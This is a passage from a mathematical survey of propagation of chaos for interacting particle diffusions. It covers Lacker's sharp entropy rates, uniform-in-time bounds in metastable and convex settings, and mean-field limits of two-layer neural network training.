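For independent particles the last expectation is zero, because g(x, ·) averages to zero under $\mu_t$. For the actual particles, the transport-type assumption implies that the conditional mean of g(X¹,X³) given X¹ and X² has mean square at most γH₃. The weaker bound just proved shows that H₃ is of order 1/N², so the last expectation is of order 1/N at most. The whole sum is of order k + k²/N, which is at most 2k because k ≤ N.

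This replaces k³/N² by k²/N² in the inequality. Iterating the inequality again with this better term gives $H_k(T)$ of order (k/N)². With k = N, the new inequality also implies that the entropy of the whole system stays bounded as N grows, which does not follow from the crude estimate.

We can check the result by hand for particles that drift towards their average, b(x,y) = y − x. If they start as independent standard normals, then $H_N(t)=(t+t^2)/4$, which is ½ at t = 1. For groups of k particles, with k much smaller than N, the entropy at t = 1 is about 1.1(k/N)².

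### The theorem and what it corrected

Lacker's theorem asks for four things:

- the entropy of k particles at time zero is at most $C_0(k/N)^2$ for every k, which holds with $C_0=0$ for an independent start;
- M is finite;
- the transport-type inequality holds with a finite γ up to time T;
- the limit equation, with $\mu_t$ held fixed in its drift, has a solution that is unique in law, for one particle and for independent copies.

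If also N ≥ 6e^{cT}, then for every k up to N

$$H_k(T)\le 2C\,\frac{k^2}{N^2}+C\exp\big(-2N(e^{-cT}-k/N)_+^2\big),\qquad C=8\big(C_0+\tfrac12(1+c)MT\big)e^{6cT},$$

where the subscript + means that a negative number counts as zero. For small k/N, Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of order k/N. The dimension doesn't appear in the exponent of N. It enters through C, which is typically proportional to d.

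The theorem covers bounded interactions, including discontinuous ones, and Lipschitz interactions if the initial law satisfies a transport inequality for $W_2$. It also covers some discontinuous interactions that grow linearly, for which nobody had proved propagation of chaos, even without a rate.

According to Lacker, many people apparently believed that √(k/N), the rate that subadditivity gives, was the best possible in total variation. The Gaussian example in the last section shows that (k/N)² is the best possible rate for the entropy.

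For Lipschitz interactions, the squared $W_2$ distance between the laws is also of order (k/N)², whereas Sznitman's coupling gives k/N. In Arnese and Lacker's version, the coupling that achieves the better rate drives the k limiting particles with the new Brownian motions from the group's own equation. This shared noise already includes the random fluctuations in the force from particles outside the group, so each particle is separated from its limiting partner by the conditional drift error. The mean square of this error, summed over the group and integrated over time, is exactly 4H_k when the particles start independently.

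The constant C is far from optimal. We can improve it by reversing the order of the two laws and bounding the entropy of the product law with respect to the law of the k particles. Every average is then over independent particles, so the cross terms vanish immediately and one climb is enough. Lacker proves this version only for bounded interactions, with the same form of bound and $C=(C_0+2cT)e^{2cT}$. Pinsker's inequality converts a bound on either entropy into a bound on the total variation distance. The table gives the results for one particle among a million when |b| ≤ 1 and the particles start independently.

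| Time T | Total variation bound from $H(P^{1,N}\vert\mu)$ | Total variation bound from $H(\mu\vert P^{1,N})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.000004 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 0.000015 |
| 5 | above 1, so no information | 0.0005 |

### Drifts that depend on the whole measure

The drift so far has been an average of pairwise terms, but it can also be a general function V($\mu^N_t$, x) of the empirical measure and the position x. Lacker's 2021 paper treated drifts with a rapidly converging power series in the measure and obtained an entropy of order $k^{3-\varepsilon}/N^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any small ε > 0. In March 2026, Arnese and Lacker obtained the order (k/N)² under conditions that are easier to check. V must have bounded derivatives in the position and in the measure up to order six, the initial law must have Gaussian-type tails, the particles must start independently, and the noise must be nonzero.

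Their proof expands the drift around the limit law. The flat derivative δV(μ,x,y) describes how the drift at x changes when one moves a little mass to y. With it,

$$V(\mu^N_t,x)-V(\mu_t,x)=\int\delta V(\mu_t,x,y)\,(\mu^N_t-\mu_t)(dy)+r(x).$$

The integral averages a function of two positions over the particles, so it is a pairwise interaction and the argument above applies. The remainder r is quadratic in the difference between the two measures. It adds a term of order $k\,\mathbb E|r(X^1_t)|^2$ to the differential inequality, and the rate still holds if $\mathbb E|r(X^1_t)|^2$ is of order 1/N².

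That size is plausible because averages of a fixed function differ from their limits by about 1/√N, and r involves a product of two such errors. With two bounded derivatives, |r| is at most a constant times the squared $W_1$ distance between the measures. In one dimension this squared distance is of order 1/N, which is small enough. In ten dimensions the $W_1$ distance is of order $N^{-1/10}$, so the same argument bounds the mean square of r only by about $N^{-4/10}$. For a million particles that is 0.004, but the proof needs 10⁻¹².

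Arnese and Lacker use the smoothness of $|r|^2$ as a function of the empirical measure instead of the Wasserstein distance. The tools come from work on weak bounds, which usually gives an estimate of order 1/N. Here the coefficient of 1/N depends on second derivatives at the limit law, and these vanish because $|r|^2$ is of fourth order in the difference between the empirical measure and the limit law. The average of N independent standard normals behaves in the same way, since its square has mean 1/N and its fourth power has mean 3/N². To make this rigorous, the proof compares the particle system with the limit equation twice, gaining a factor 1/N each time. The comparisons use four derivatives of $|r|^2$, which already contains two derivatives of V, so the proof needs six in total.

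Six derivatives are probably not necessary, according to the paper. It cites an earlier result that needed only three bounded derivatives in the measure but gave the slower rate k/N for the squared $W_2$ distance.

Some smoothness in the measure is necessary, though. The drift in the last section's example, a $W_1$ distance to the law of Brownian motion, is Lipschitz in the measure, yet the rate gets worse as the dimension grows. Smooth pairwise forces do better because the entropy formula for one particle involves only the mean of the drift error conditional on that particle's path. The drift errors from these forces have typical size 1/√N and can take either sign, so conditioning averages them down to order 1/N. The error from a distance is never negative, so it does not cancel in this way.

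The $W_1$ distance to a fixed law is not differentiable at that law, like |x| at zero, so the expansion around the limit has no first-order term.

### Singular forces and other extensions

The transport-type inequality requires b to have Gaussian-type tails, so it is the obstacle to treating forces that blow up when particles meet. Han (2022) observes in *Entropic Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Diffusion with L^p Interactions* that the proof uses the inequality only for the conditional laws of particle k+1, and bounds the densities of those laws instead. This gives the rate (k/N)² for particles on a torus when the interaction is divergence-free and its p-th power is integrable for some p > d.

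The proof requires the initial joint density of all N particles to lie between 1/λ and λ, with the same λ for every N. This is a strong condition, because for independent particles that density is a product of N factors, so the initial law must be uniform. The proof also needs M to be finite, which excludes the kernel that describes vortices in a two-dimensional fluid. That kernel grows like 1/|x| near zero, so its square isn't integrable. Cattiaux (2024), in *Entropy on the Path Space and Application to Singular Diffusions*, considers it very hard to prove chaos for such kernels by Lacker's method, and proves it by compactness, without a rate. Arnese and Lacker cite later work that combines the hierarchy with other entropy estimates to get sharp rates for certain singular forces.

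Other recent results gain generality and give up the sharp rate:

- Hao, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos and Fluctuations for Kinetic McKean-Vlasov SDEs*, treat particles with positions and velocities, where the noise acts only on the velocities and the force may be unbounded and discontinuous. They bound the entropy of all N paths first, so k particles get the rate k/N. The initial law need only be exchangeable, with bounded entropy relative to the product law.
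- For forces with at most linear growth and no further condition, Han proves k/N, and only up to a fixed time that depends on the system.
- Miannay's 2026 bound for potentials with polynomial growth, quoted earlier, concerns the $W_2$ distance for all N particles. Passing from it to k of them also gives k/N for the squared distance.

Belomestny and Morozova (2026), in *Density-Dependent McKean–Vlasov Diffusions*, study a drift that depends on the density of particles at the particle's own position. A finite system has no density, so they estimate one with a histogram, whose cells must be narrow enough not to blur the density but wide enough to contain many particles. With the best width, the entropy of k particles is at most of order $kN^{-2/(d+2)}$, up to logarithms. For $k=1$ and $N=10^6$, this factor is 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.1 in ten. Arnese and Lacker's theorem doesn't apply,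 because the value of a density at a point isn't even a continuous function of the measure in Wasserstein distance.

For pairwise forces, Arnese and Lacker list further extensions of the hierarchy method to non-exchangeable particles, interactions through the noise, bounds in Fisher information, and expansions of the k-particle law with the product law as the leading term.

### Which networks the theorems cover

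For a two-layer network with squared loss, the interaction between neurons is pairwise and equals $-\nabla_wK(w,w')$, so Lacker's theorem applies if each neuron receives its own Gaussian noise. If the neurons are tanh and the input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, the component of the interaction along a unit vector $u$ is an average of $u\cdot x$ times a number between −1 and 1. Since $u\cdot x$ has variance one, the interaction has length at most 1 in any input dimension, and the table above applies without changes. The drift due to the labels and any weight decay are part of $b_0$, whose size doesn't affect the bound.

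With the logistic loss, the average over neurons sits inside an exponential, and one needs the 2026 theorem. The expansion around the limiting output f(x) gives the pairwise part

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{e^{\,yf(x)}}{(1+e^{\,yf(x)})^2}\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\Big],$$

and the remainder is quadratic in the difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks. The six derivatives exist and are bounded if the activation is smooth, like tanh, the inputs are bounded and only the input weights train. They are not bounded if the output weights train too, because the derivative of aσ(w·x) with respect to w grows with a.

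Both theorems depend on the strength of the noise. If the noise term is $\sqrt{2\lambda}\,dB$ instead of $\sqrt2\,dB$, the factor ¼ in the entropy formula becomes 1/(4λ) and c becomes c/λ. For the tanh network at T = 1, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor $e^{6cT}$ in C from about 400 to 10²⁶. At λ = 0, a neuron's starting point determines its path. The paths of the finite network then typically have probability zero under the limit law, so the relative entropy is infinite. Neither theorem therefore covers plain gradient descent. Arnese and Lacker note that sharp rates for systems without noise are known only in weaker metrics.

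## When do the bounds hold for all time, and when do they fail?

The constants in the coupling bound and in Lacker's entropy bound grow exponentially with time. This is unavoidable under a Lipschitz condition alone, because in some systems the error does grow that fast. A uniform-in-time bound, which has one constant for all t, needs a further assumption, usually a force that brings particles and their partners back together. Such bounds matter when one runs the particles until they settle, because they compare the particles' long-run state with the limit's equilibrium. Two simple systems show how this comparison can fail.

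### A wandering centre of mass

Let the particles attract one another and feel no other force:

$$dX^i_t=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla W(X^i_t-X^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t ,$$

where W is even, so that W(−x) = W(x). The force of particle j on particle i is then the opposite of the force of i on j, and the forces cancel in the sum over all particles. Only the noise moves the centre of mass. Each particle receives noise of variance 2t in every coordinate, so the centre of mass gains variance 2t/N, while the mean of the limit law stays fixed.

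For N = 1,000 this variance reaches 1 at t = 500. In the first section's example, W(x) = x²/2 on the line with a standard normal start, the cloud keeps a width of about 1, so by then its centre has typically moved by a full width. The $W_2$ distance between the law of one particle and its limit is $\sqrt{1+2t/N}-1$, which is 0.41 at t = 500 and grows without bound for any fixed N, though more slowly when N is larger.

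If W is strongly convex, the solution of the limit equation still converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium with the same mean as the initial law. Delarue and Tse (2021), in *Uniform in Time Weak Propagation of Chaos on the Torus*, point to such systems as evidence that an attracting equilibrium of the limit does not guarantee a bound that is uniform in time.

Florent Malrieu fixed this by subtracting the centre of mass from every particle. For W(x) = x²/2, the gap between a recentred particle and its partner in the synchronous coupling is then exactly the average of the partners. The partners are N independent standard normals, so the typical gap is 1/√N at every time, or 0.03 for 1,000 particles. Adding a weak drift −εx towards the origin also works, because the variance of the centre of mass then settles at 1/(εN).

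### Two wells

Now let each particle on the line feel the potential V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has wells at −1 and 1, and a pull towards the average $\bar X$ of the system:

$$dX^i_t=-V'(X^i_t)\,dt-(X^i_t-\bar X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,\sigma\,dB^i_t .$$

This is the main example of Monmarché (2025), in *Long-time propagation of chaos and exit times for metastable mean-field particle systems*. In the limit, a stationary law with mean m has a density proportional to

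$$\exp\!\big(-(x^4/4-mx)/\sigma^2\big),$$

and the mean of this density must come out as m again. The value m = 0 always works. When σ is below about 0.68, two more solutions ±m* appear, because the attraction is then strong enough to hold most of the particles in one well. At σ = ½, m* is about 0.79, and the law with this mean puts 96% of its mass on positive positions.

The system of N particles has only one invariant law, with density proportional to $e^{-U/\sigma^2}$, where U is the total energy. Since U doesn't change when all the particles switch sign, each particle is positive with probability ½ under this law. If the particles start independently from the limit law with mean m*, the mean-field limit keeps that law for all time, but for any fixed N the law of one particle converges to the symmetric one-particle marginal of the invariant law. The total variation error eventually exceeds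 0.45 for every N, so no bound that vanishes as N grows can hold for all t.

The same reasoning applies whenever the limit has two stationary laws and the particle system has only one. If a uniform bound held starting from each of the two stationary laws, the invariant law of one particle would have to converge to both as N grows, which is impossible. This is why Gong, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for second order interacting particle systems*, expect uniform bounds only when the limit equation has a unique equilibrium.

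### How long the approximation lasts

In the double well, the failure takes a time of order $e^{cN}$ to appear, for some c > 0. The average of the particles follows the limit up to fluctuations of typical size 1/√N, but to leave the right-hand well it has to move from 0.79 to 0 against the drift. The independent noises of the N particles combine to push it that far with probability about $e^{-cN}$.

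Monmarché proves much of this picture for particles that attract one another quadratically and start independently. Let $t_N$ be the mean time until the average leaves a region around a stable value such as m*. This time is at least of order $e^{aN}$ for some a > 0. From t = 1 until shortly before $t_N$ (the gap is a logarithmic factor), the entropy of all N particles relative to independent draws from the stationary law is at most

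$$C\,(Ne^{-\lambda t}+1).$$

By subadditivity, k particles then have entropy of order k/N once t exceeds (log N)/λ. Grönwall's inequality would give a bound only for times of order log N. The exit time is also nearly memoryless, so a system that has stayed in the well for time $t_N$ stays for another $t_N$ with probability close to 1/e (about 0.37), as a new system would.

The proof changes the drift outside the region to remove the other wells. The modified system has a single equilibrium and satisfies a uniform bound, and it coincides with the original until the average leaves the region.

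Banerjee (2026), in *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds*, finds the exact exponential rate at which the time the approximation lasts grows with N, for N particles on a circle with a general smooth pairwise potential. The limit equation moves downhill on the free energy, which is the interaction energy of a law plus the temperature times its relative entropy with respect to the uniform law. Suppose the starting law flows to a local minimum of the free energy that is not the global one, and let D measure the barrier between this minimum and a deeper one. For every ε > 0, the approximation holds up to time $e^{N(D-\varepsilon)}$ and fails at times that grow faster than $e^{N(D+\varepsilon)}$. The theorem treats two laws as the same if one is a rotation of the other, and assumes finitely many critical points up to rotation and minima of distinct energies. With D = 0.01, $e^{ND}$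 is about 22,000 for 1,000 particles and about 10⁴³ for 10,000.

Banerjee also shows that the approximation can hold for all time without a unique equilibrium. It holds if the free energy has one global minimum up to rotation and the starting law flows to it. The symmetric double well does not meet this condition, because its two stable laws have equal free energy.

Another way to get a uniform bound is to discard the runs that have switched wells. In *On uniform in time propagation of chaos in metastable cases*, Journel and Le Bris (2025) prove such a bound for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, conditioned on the average spin staying positive. Each particle in this model is a spin of value −1 or 1 that tends to align with the average.

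### Convex potentials

The oldest uniform bounds concern particles with a confining potential V and an interaction potential W:

$$dX^i_t=-\nabla V(X^i_t)\,dt-\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla W(X^i_t-X^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t .$$

Assume that W is even and convex, and that V is strongly convex, meaning $(\nabla V(x)-\nabla V(y))\cdot(x-y)\ge\alpha|x-y|^2$ for some α > 0. We again pair each particle with a partner that shares its noise, and let $D^i=X^i-\bar X^i$ be the gap. We now use the direction of each force as well as its size, whereas in the Lipschitz argument we used only the size.

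The confining force shrinks the sum of the $|D^i|^2$ at rate 2α. The interaction contributes, for each pair of particles, a negative multiple of

$$(D^i-D^j)\cdot\big(\nabla W(X^i-X^j)-\nabla W(\bar X^i-\bar X^j)\big).$$

The first factor is the difference between the two arguments of ∇W, so convexity makes the product nonnegative, and the interaction can only shrink the gaps. The sampling error, of typical size $s/\sqrt{N-1}$, is all that pushes the pairs apart. The root mean square gap e(t) therefore satisfies

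$$e'\le-\alpha e+\frac s{\sqrt{N-1}},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad e(t)\le\frac{s}{\alpha\sqrt{N-1}}\,(1-e^{-\alpha t}).$$

For α = s = 1 and a million particles, the new bound is at most 0.001 at every time, whereas the Lipschitz bound had reached 11 at t = 5. As α tends to 0, the new bound becomes $st/\sqrt{N-1}$, which grows only linearly in t. The example of particles without confinement shows that the error itself can grow in this case.

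Around 2001, Malrieu gave uniform bounds in this setting for both the squared $W_2$ distance and the relative entropy, each of order k/N for k particles. Miannay found that the entropy proof does not control the high moments that arise when the forces grow polynomially, though the $W_2$ bound still holds. Miannay recovers the entropy rate when ∇W is Lipschitz or the particles move in one dimension. Otherwise, if the initial laws satisfy suitable conditions, the proven entropy bound is larger by a factor $(\log N)^m$, where m is the degree of growth. For W(x) = |x|³/3, which physicists use for granular media, m = 2 and the factor is about 191 for a million particles.

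If W satisfies the same inequality as V only with a negative constant $\lambda_W$ in place of α, Miannay's bounds still hold as long as $\alpha+2\lambda_W>0$.

### Reflecting the noise

A double-well V is convex only far from the origin. Near the top of the barrier, the drift pushes a particle and its partner apart. Synchronous coupling can't counteract this because the two share the same noise, which cancels in their difference. *An Elementary Approach to Uniform in Time Propagation of Chaos* (Durmus, Eberle and colleagues, 2018) uses a coupling in which the noise helps bring them together.

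In reflection coupling, the partner receives the particle's noise reflected in the hyperplane perpendicular to the line between them. In one dimension, this is the opposite noise. Parallel to the hyperplane, the two still receive the same noise, but the distance r between them now fluctuates like a Brownian motion with variance 8t, which can bring it to zero. Once the two are very close, the construction switches back to shared noise so that the reflected noise doesn't separate them again.

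Random fluctuations alone do not reduce the average distance. They do reduce the average of a concave function of it. If a distance of 1 changes to 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average stays at 1, but the average of its square root falls from 1 to 0.71. Durmus and colleagues therefore construct an increasing concave function f, comparable to r itself, that satisfies

$$4f''(r)-r\,\kappa(r)\,f'(r)\le-2c\,f(r)$$

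for some c > 0. Here κ(r) is a lower bound on how strongly the confining force pulls together two points at distance r. It may be negative for small r and must be positive for large r. Where the force pushes the pair apart, the term with f″ compensates. Without interaction, the average of f(r) then decays like $e^{-2ct}$.

The interaction enters as a perturbation. If ∇W changes by at most η f(r) between points at distance r, and η < c, then for particles that start independently from the limit's initial law

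$$\mathbb E\,f\big(|X^i_t-\bar X^i_t|\big)\le\frac{C\eta}{2(c-\eta)\sqrt N}\qquad\text{for all }t .$$

The theorem bounds the $W_1$ distance at the usual rate 1/√N, with a constant C that doesn't depend on t. It requires finite fourth moments and a mild extra condition on the forces.

The condition η < c can be restrictive. For V(x) = |x|⁴ − a|x|², the barrier between the wells has height a²/4, and for large a the constant c is exponentially small in a². The interaction must then be very weak, which rules out the strong attraction that creates several equilibria. The method also can't use the convexity of W, although a convex interaction should be able to compensate for a non-convex V.

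### Entropy that decays

The coupling methods give a bound of order k/N on the squared distance between the law of k particles and its mean-field limit. Lacker and Le Flem obtain the sharp rate (k/N)² for all time by adding a decay term to the hierarchy from the last section.

That argument followed the entropy of whole paths, which can never decrease, because a longer path contains the shorter one. The entropy of the positions at a single time can decrease. For two diffusions with noise √2 dB, with laws ν and μ at time t and drifts that differ by δ, it satisfies

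$$\frac{d}{dt}H(\nu|\mu)=\int\delta\cdot\nabla\log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\,d\nu-I(\nu|\mu),\qquad I(\nu|\mu)=\int\Big|\nabla\log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\Big|^2d\nu .$$

Here I is the relative Fisher information. A law μ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant η if H(ν|μ) ≤ η I(ν|μ) for every law ν. The standard normal law satisfies it with η = ½, and equality holds when ν is the same normal shifted by m, since then H = m²/2 and I = m². If μ satisfies the inequality, the law of k independent copies satisfies it with the same constant.

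Suppose the limit law $\mu_t$ satisfies the inequality with one η for all t. Half of the Fisher information absorbs the drift error, and the other half gives decay. With γ from the transport-type inequality of the last section, the entropy of k particles satisfies, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the constants,

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}\le-\frac1{2\eta}H_k+C\,\frac{k^3}{N^2}+\frac\gamma2\,k\,(H_{k+1}-H_k).$$

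If H_k has the form ak³/N², the last term is about (3γ/2)H_k. The decay is larger than this term if 1/(2η) > 3γ/2, or γη < ⅓. Lacker and Le Flem stated their theorem for γη < ½, but Arnese and Lacker later pointed out that the proof needs γη < ⅓. Under this condition, and if the particles start out independent, H_k is at most C(k/N)² for all time. Strong noise helps to meet the condition, so Lacker and Le Flem describe it as high temperature. Their proof assumes almost nothing about the particle system itself, whereas Malrieu's approach used a log-Sobolev inequality for the N-particle law with a constant independent of N.

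One still has to find limits whose log-Sobolev constant stays bounded. If the drift $b_t$ of the limit satisfies $(b_t(x)-b_t(y))\cdot(x-y)\le L|x-y|^2$, an argument of Malrieu's gives

$$\eta_t\le e^{2Lt}\eta_0+\frac{e^{2Lt}-1}{2L}.$$

For L = −1 and a start at η₀ = ½, the constant never exceeds ½. For L = 1 the formula allows about 22,000 at t = 5. Monmarché, Ren and Wang (2024), in *Time-uniform log-Sobolev inequalities and applications to propagation of chaos*, prove uniform log-Sobolev inequalities in two situations where L is positive:

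- The drift pulls points together when they are far from the origin, and the noise exceeds an explicit threshold.
- The drift is a controlled perturbation of a fixed drift whose own stationary law satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality.

These results extend the sharp rate to a wider class of smooth interactions. They also give a uniform-in-time bound on all N particles together for two-dimensional vortices in a quadratic confining potential, where the interaction blows up when two vortices meet.

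The method needs noise in every coordinate. In systems of positions and velocities, the noise usually acts only on the velocities, so entropy dissipates only in those directions. Gong and colleagues add a Fisher information with mixed position and velocity terms, whose time derivative supplies the missing dissipation, and get uniform bounds for Lipschitz forces when the noise is strong. *Propagation of Chaos in Relative Entropy with Weak Initial Conditions* (Huang, 2025) treats long times for such systems, and for systems whose drift depends on the past, without a log-Sobolev inequality. The starting laws need only be close in $W_2$. For example, if all N particles start at $x+1/\sqrt N$ and the limit starts at x, the relative entropy between the starting laws is infinite, but their $W_2$ distance for the whole system is 1.

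### Averages on a circle or torus

Particles on a circle, or on its higher-dimensional version, the torus, need no confining force, because Brownian motion spreads evenly over a compact space by itself. Delarue and Tse prove weak bounds there. For a smooth function Φ of the empirical measure,

$$\big|\mathbb E\,\Phi(\mu^N_t)-\Phi(\mu_t)\big|\le\frac CN\qquad\text{for all }t .$$

The proof uses the semigroup formula of Mischler and colleagues, which expresses the error as an integral over the time r for which the limit equation runs. The integrand is of order 1/N times a measure of how strongly the limit at time r depends on its initial law. If this dependence decays like $e^{-\lambda r}$, the integral is at most a constant times 1/(λN), however large t is.

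This decay holds if the drift depends only weakly on the empirical measure. It also holds for a pairwise potential W of any strength if all its Fourier coefficients are nonnegative. On the circle, one example is W(x) = K cos x with K > 0, which makes particles repel one another and has the uniform law as its only equilibrium. The centre of mass may still wander, but a rotation doesn't change the uniform law.

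With the opposite sign, W(x) = −K cos x, the particles attract one another and are the oscillators of the noisy Kuramoto model. With noise √2 dB and K > 2 they synchronize, and the limit has a continuum of equilibria, made up of a clustered law and all its rotations, as well as the unstable uniform law. A cluster stays in place in the limit, but Banerjee recalls that with N oscillators its phase performs a Brownian motion over times of order N, so the law of one oscillator slowly spreads over the whole circle.

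This motion doesn't affect the shape of the cluster. Delarue and Tse prove a 1/N error bound for all time if Φ doesn't change under rotation and the initial law is at a positive distance from the uniform law. One such Φ is the squared length of the average of the oscillators' unit vectors, which measures how synchronized they are. If the system starts from the uniform law, the limit stays there, but in the finite system fluctuations of size 1/√N grow exponentially and form a cluster after a time of order log N.

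### Monotone drifts and the smallness condition

For drifts V(μ, x) that depend on the whole empirical measure, Arnese and Lacker prove a uniform version of their 2026 theorem. Besides the six bounded derivatives, the independent start and the Gaussian-type tails, it has two assumptions. The drift must be monotone, so that for some λ > 0 and any two random positions X and Y with laws μ and ν,

$$\mathbb E\big[(V(\mu,X)-V(\nu,Y))\cdot(X-Y)\big]\le-\lambda\,\mathbb E|X-Y|^2 .$$

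The interaction must also be small. The rate at which the drift changes as the surrounding mass moves must stay below $\lambda/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58λ. For a pairwise force, this rate is the derivative of b(x,y) in y. If the interaction is this small, the entropy of k particles is of order (k/N)² for all time. The initial distribution need not satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, because the noise creates one after a fixed time and the finite-time theorem covers the interval before then.

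If the drift is the downhill direction of an energy Ψ(μ), monotonicity is equivalent to strong displacement convexity of Ψ:

$$\Psi(\mathrm{law}(sX+(1-s)Y))\le s\,\Psi(\mu)+(1-s)\,\Psi(\nu)-\tfrac\lambda2 s(1-s)\,\mathbb E|X-Y|^2$$

for every s between 0 and 1 and every pair X, Y with laws μ and ν. Plain displacement convexity is the case λ = 0. The path from ν to μ here moves the particles, whereas ordinary convexity uses mixtures. Halfway between a point mass at 0 and a point mass at 2, the moving path has a point mass at 1, while the mixture has half its mass at 0 and half at 2. The energy of quadratic attraction is proportional to the variance. It is zero at both ends and at the moving midpoint, but positive for the mixture, so it is displacement convex and not convex under mixing. For the squared loss of a network the situation is the reverse, since the loss is convex under mixing and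 in general not displacement convex, so uniform bounds for noisy training need other arguments.

Arnese and Lacker doubt that the smallness condition is necessary when the drift is monotone, but except for stationary laws, nobody has removed it for the sharp rate, even when the forces are pairwise. Their doubt is supported by the earlier example of particles on a line with a pull −x towards the origin and a pull of strength c towards the average, started independently from the stationary limit law. Here λ = 1, and the theorem requires c < 0.58. With the exact constants for this system, γη = c²/(1+c)², Lacker and Le Flem's theorem covers c < 1.37. But computing the covariances directly shows that the entropy of k particles never exceeds (ck)²/(4N²), for any c > 0 and at any time.

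Without monotonicity, some restriction is still needed. Lacker and Le Flem point out that the synchronized Kuramoto model satisfies all their other assumptions, including the log-Sobolev inequality, and still has no uniform bound on its laws. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for singular $L^k$ interaction kernels with rates* proves a bound for all time by adding a Lipschitz confining force that pulls any two points together. It also requires the integral of the p-th power of the interaction to be small. The paper describes this requirement as apparently unavoidable, since a large interaction could create several stationary laws. A stronger confining force allows a stronger interaction.

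The rate is slower in this more general setting. The best smoothing width for the force is $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, which gives a $W_2$ error per particle of about the same size, or 0.03 for a million particles in two dimensions. The bound for the unsmoothed force also includes the smoothing error, which tends to zero at a rate that depends on the force.

No smallness condition is needed for some singular forces on the torus. These forces have zero divergence, so they stir the particles without compressing them into clusters. Béjar-López and colleagues proved a result for such forces that is uniform in time, but without an explicit rate.

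## How closely does a finite network follow its infinite-width limit over a fixed training time?

In general, plain gradient descent on a two-layer network lacks the features that gave bounds for all time, such as a confining force or strong noise. The first theorems about networks therefore fix a training time T and allow the error bound to grow with T.

### Four papers from 2018

In April and May 2018 four groups posted derivations of the limit. One of them, Mei and colleagues, proved both a limit and a bound. Let ε be the step size and D the number of parameters per neuron, and let training use a fresh example at every step. Write $R_N(t)$ for the loss of the network at time t, which it reaches after t/ε steps, and R(t) for the loss of the limit. With probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, at every step up to time T,

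$$|R_N(t)-R(t)|\le Ce^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/N,\varepsilon)}\;\Big(\sqrt{D+\log(N/\varepsilon)}+z\Big).$$

The constant C depends on bounds for the activation, the labels and the gradients. The right-hand side is small only if N is much larger than D and ε is much smaller than 1/D.

The other three groups proved limits without a rate. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the compactness method and also deduced chaos in Kac's sense. Although it gives no rate, their theorem covers networks whose output weights are trained, and it does not require the network's gradient to be bounded or Lipschitz. They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and found that the histograms of the trained output weights were nearly identical for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

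Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied gradient flow, or gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. If the initial distributions of the weights converge in $W_2$ as N grows, the distributions at later times converge to those of the limit flow. Their theorem covers both the logistic loss and the squared loss.

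Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden also derived the limit. Their result implies that the empirical measure converges almost surely under gradient flow, according to *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020).

### Removing the dimension from the width

A width larger than D is a heavy requirement for networks with many inputs. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed it. If the output weights stay fixed and T ≥ 1, then with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, at every step up to time T,

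$$|R_N(t)-R(t)|\le Ce^{CT}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\log N}+z}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\big)\Big).$$

The proof goes from the limit to stochastic gradient descent in four comparisons:

- the limit law with N independent neurons that follow the limit;
- these independent neurons with N interacting ones in continuous time, by synchronous coupling;
- continuous time with gradient descent in steps of size ε;
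- exact gradients with gradients from single examples.

The width affects the first two comparisons through the usual dimension-free sampling error of order 1/√N. The logarithm comes from controlling all N neurons at once.

The dimension D enters in the last comparison. The gradient from one example has D coordinates of order one, so its length is about √D, and one step adds a random error of about ε√D to a neuron's position. Errors from different steps are uncorrelated, so after T/ε steps their sum is about √(T/ε) · ε√D = √(TεD).

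If D = N = 1,000 and we ignore z and the factor $Ce^{CT}$, the width term is 0.083, whereas the 2018 bound gives about 1. For the step-size term to be as small as 0.083, ε must be about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which means about 146,000 fresh examples per unit of time. The dimension therefore affects the amount of data needed, not the width. However, if the step size is proportional to 1/N, as in Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's setting, the step-size term is of order √(D/N), so the bound is again small only when N is much larger than D.

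Training the output weights makes the bound worse, because a neuron's speed is proportional to its output weight, which can grow. The factor $e^{CT}$ becomes $e^{CT^3}$, and ε must lie below a threshold that shrinks with T. For a million neurons with C = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, the width term at T = 2 is 0.007 with fixed output weights and 3 with trained ones. With Gaussian noise added to the updates, the bound for fixed output weights keeps nearly the same form. If the output weights are also trained, the bound for noisy updates depends on D again and covers only times much shorter than log log N, because noise can push the output weights arbitrarily far.

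### When the noise of gradient descent survives

In these results the randomness of the examples disappears from the limit because the step size goes to zero. De Bortoli and colleagues let the step size depend on the width and found a case in which the noise remains. At step n they use the step size

$$\gamma N^\beta\,(n+1/h)^{-\alpha},\qquad h=(\gamma N^{\beta-1})^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

with 0 ≤ α < 1 and 0 ≤ β ≤ 1. The exponent α sets how fast the steps shrink during training, and β sets how much larger they are in wider networks. The gradient for one neuron carries a factor 1/N, so for α = 0 a neuron moves by about $\gamma N^{\beta-1}$ per step. The number h is the length of time that one step represents. The 2018 results correspond to β = 0.

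Their theorems concern a continuous-time model of this algorithm. Each random gradient is the mean gradient plus an error, and the model replaces the error with a Gaussian one that has the same covariance Σ. With batches of M examples,

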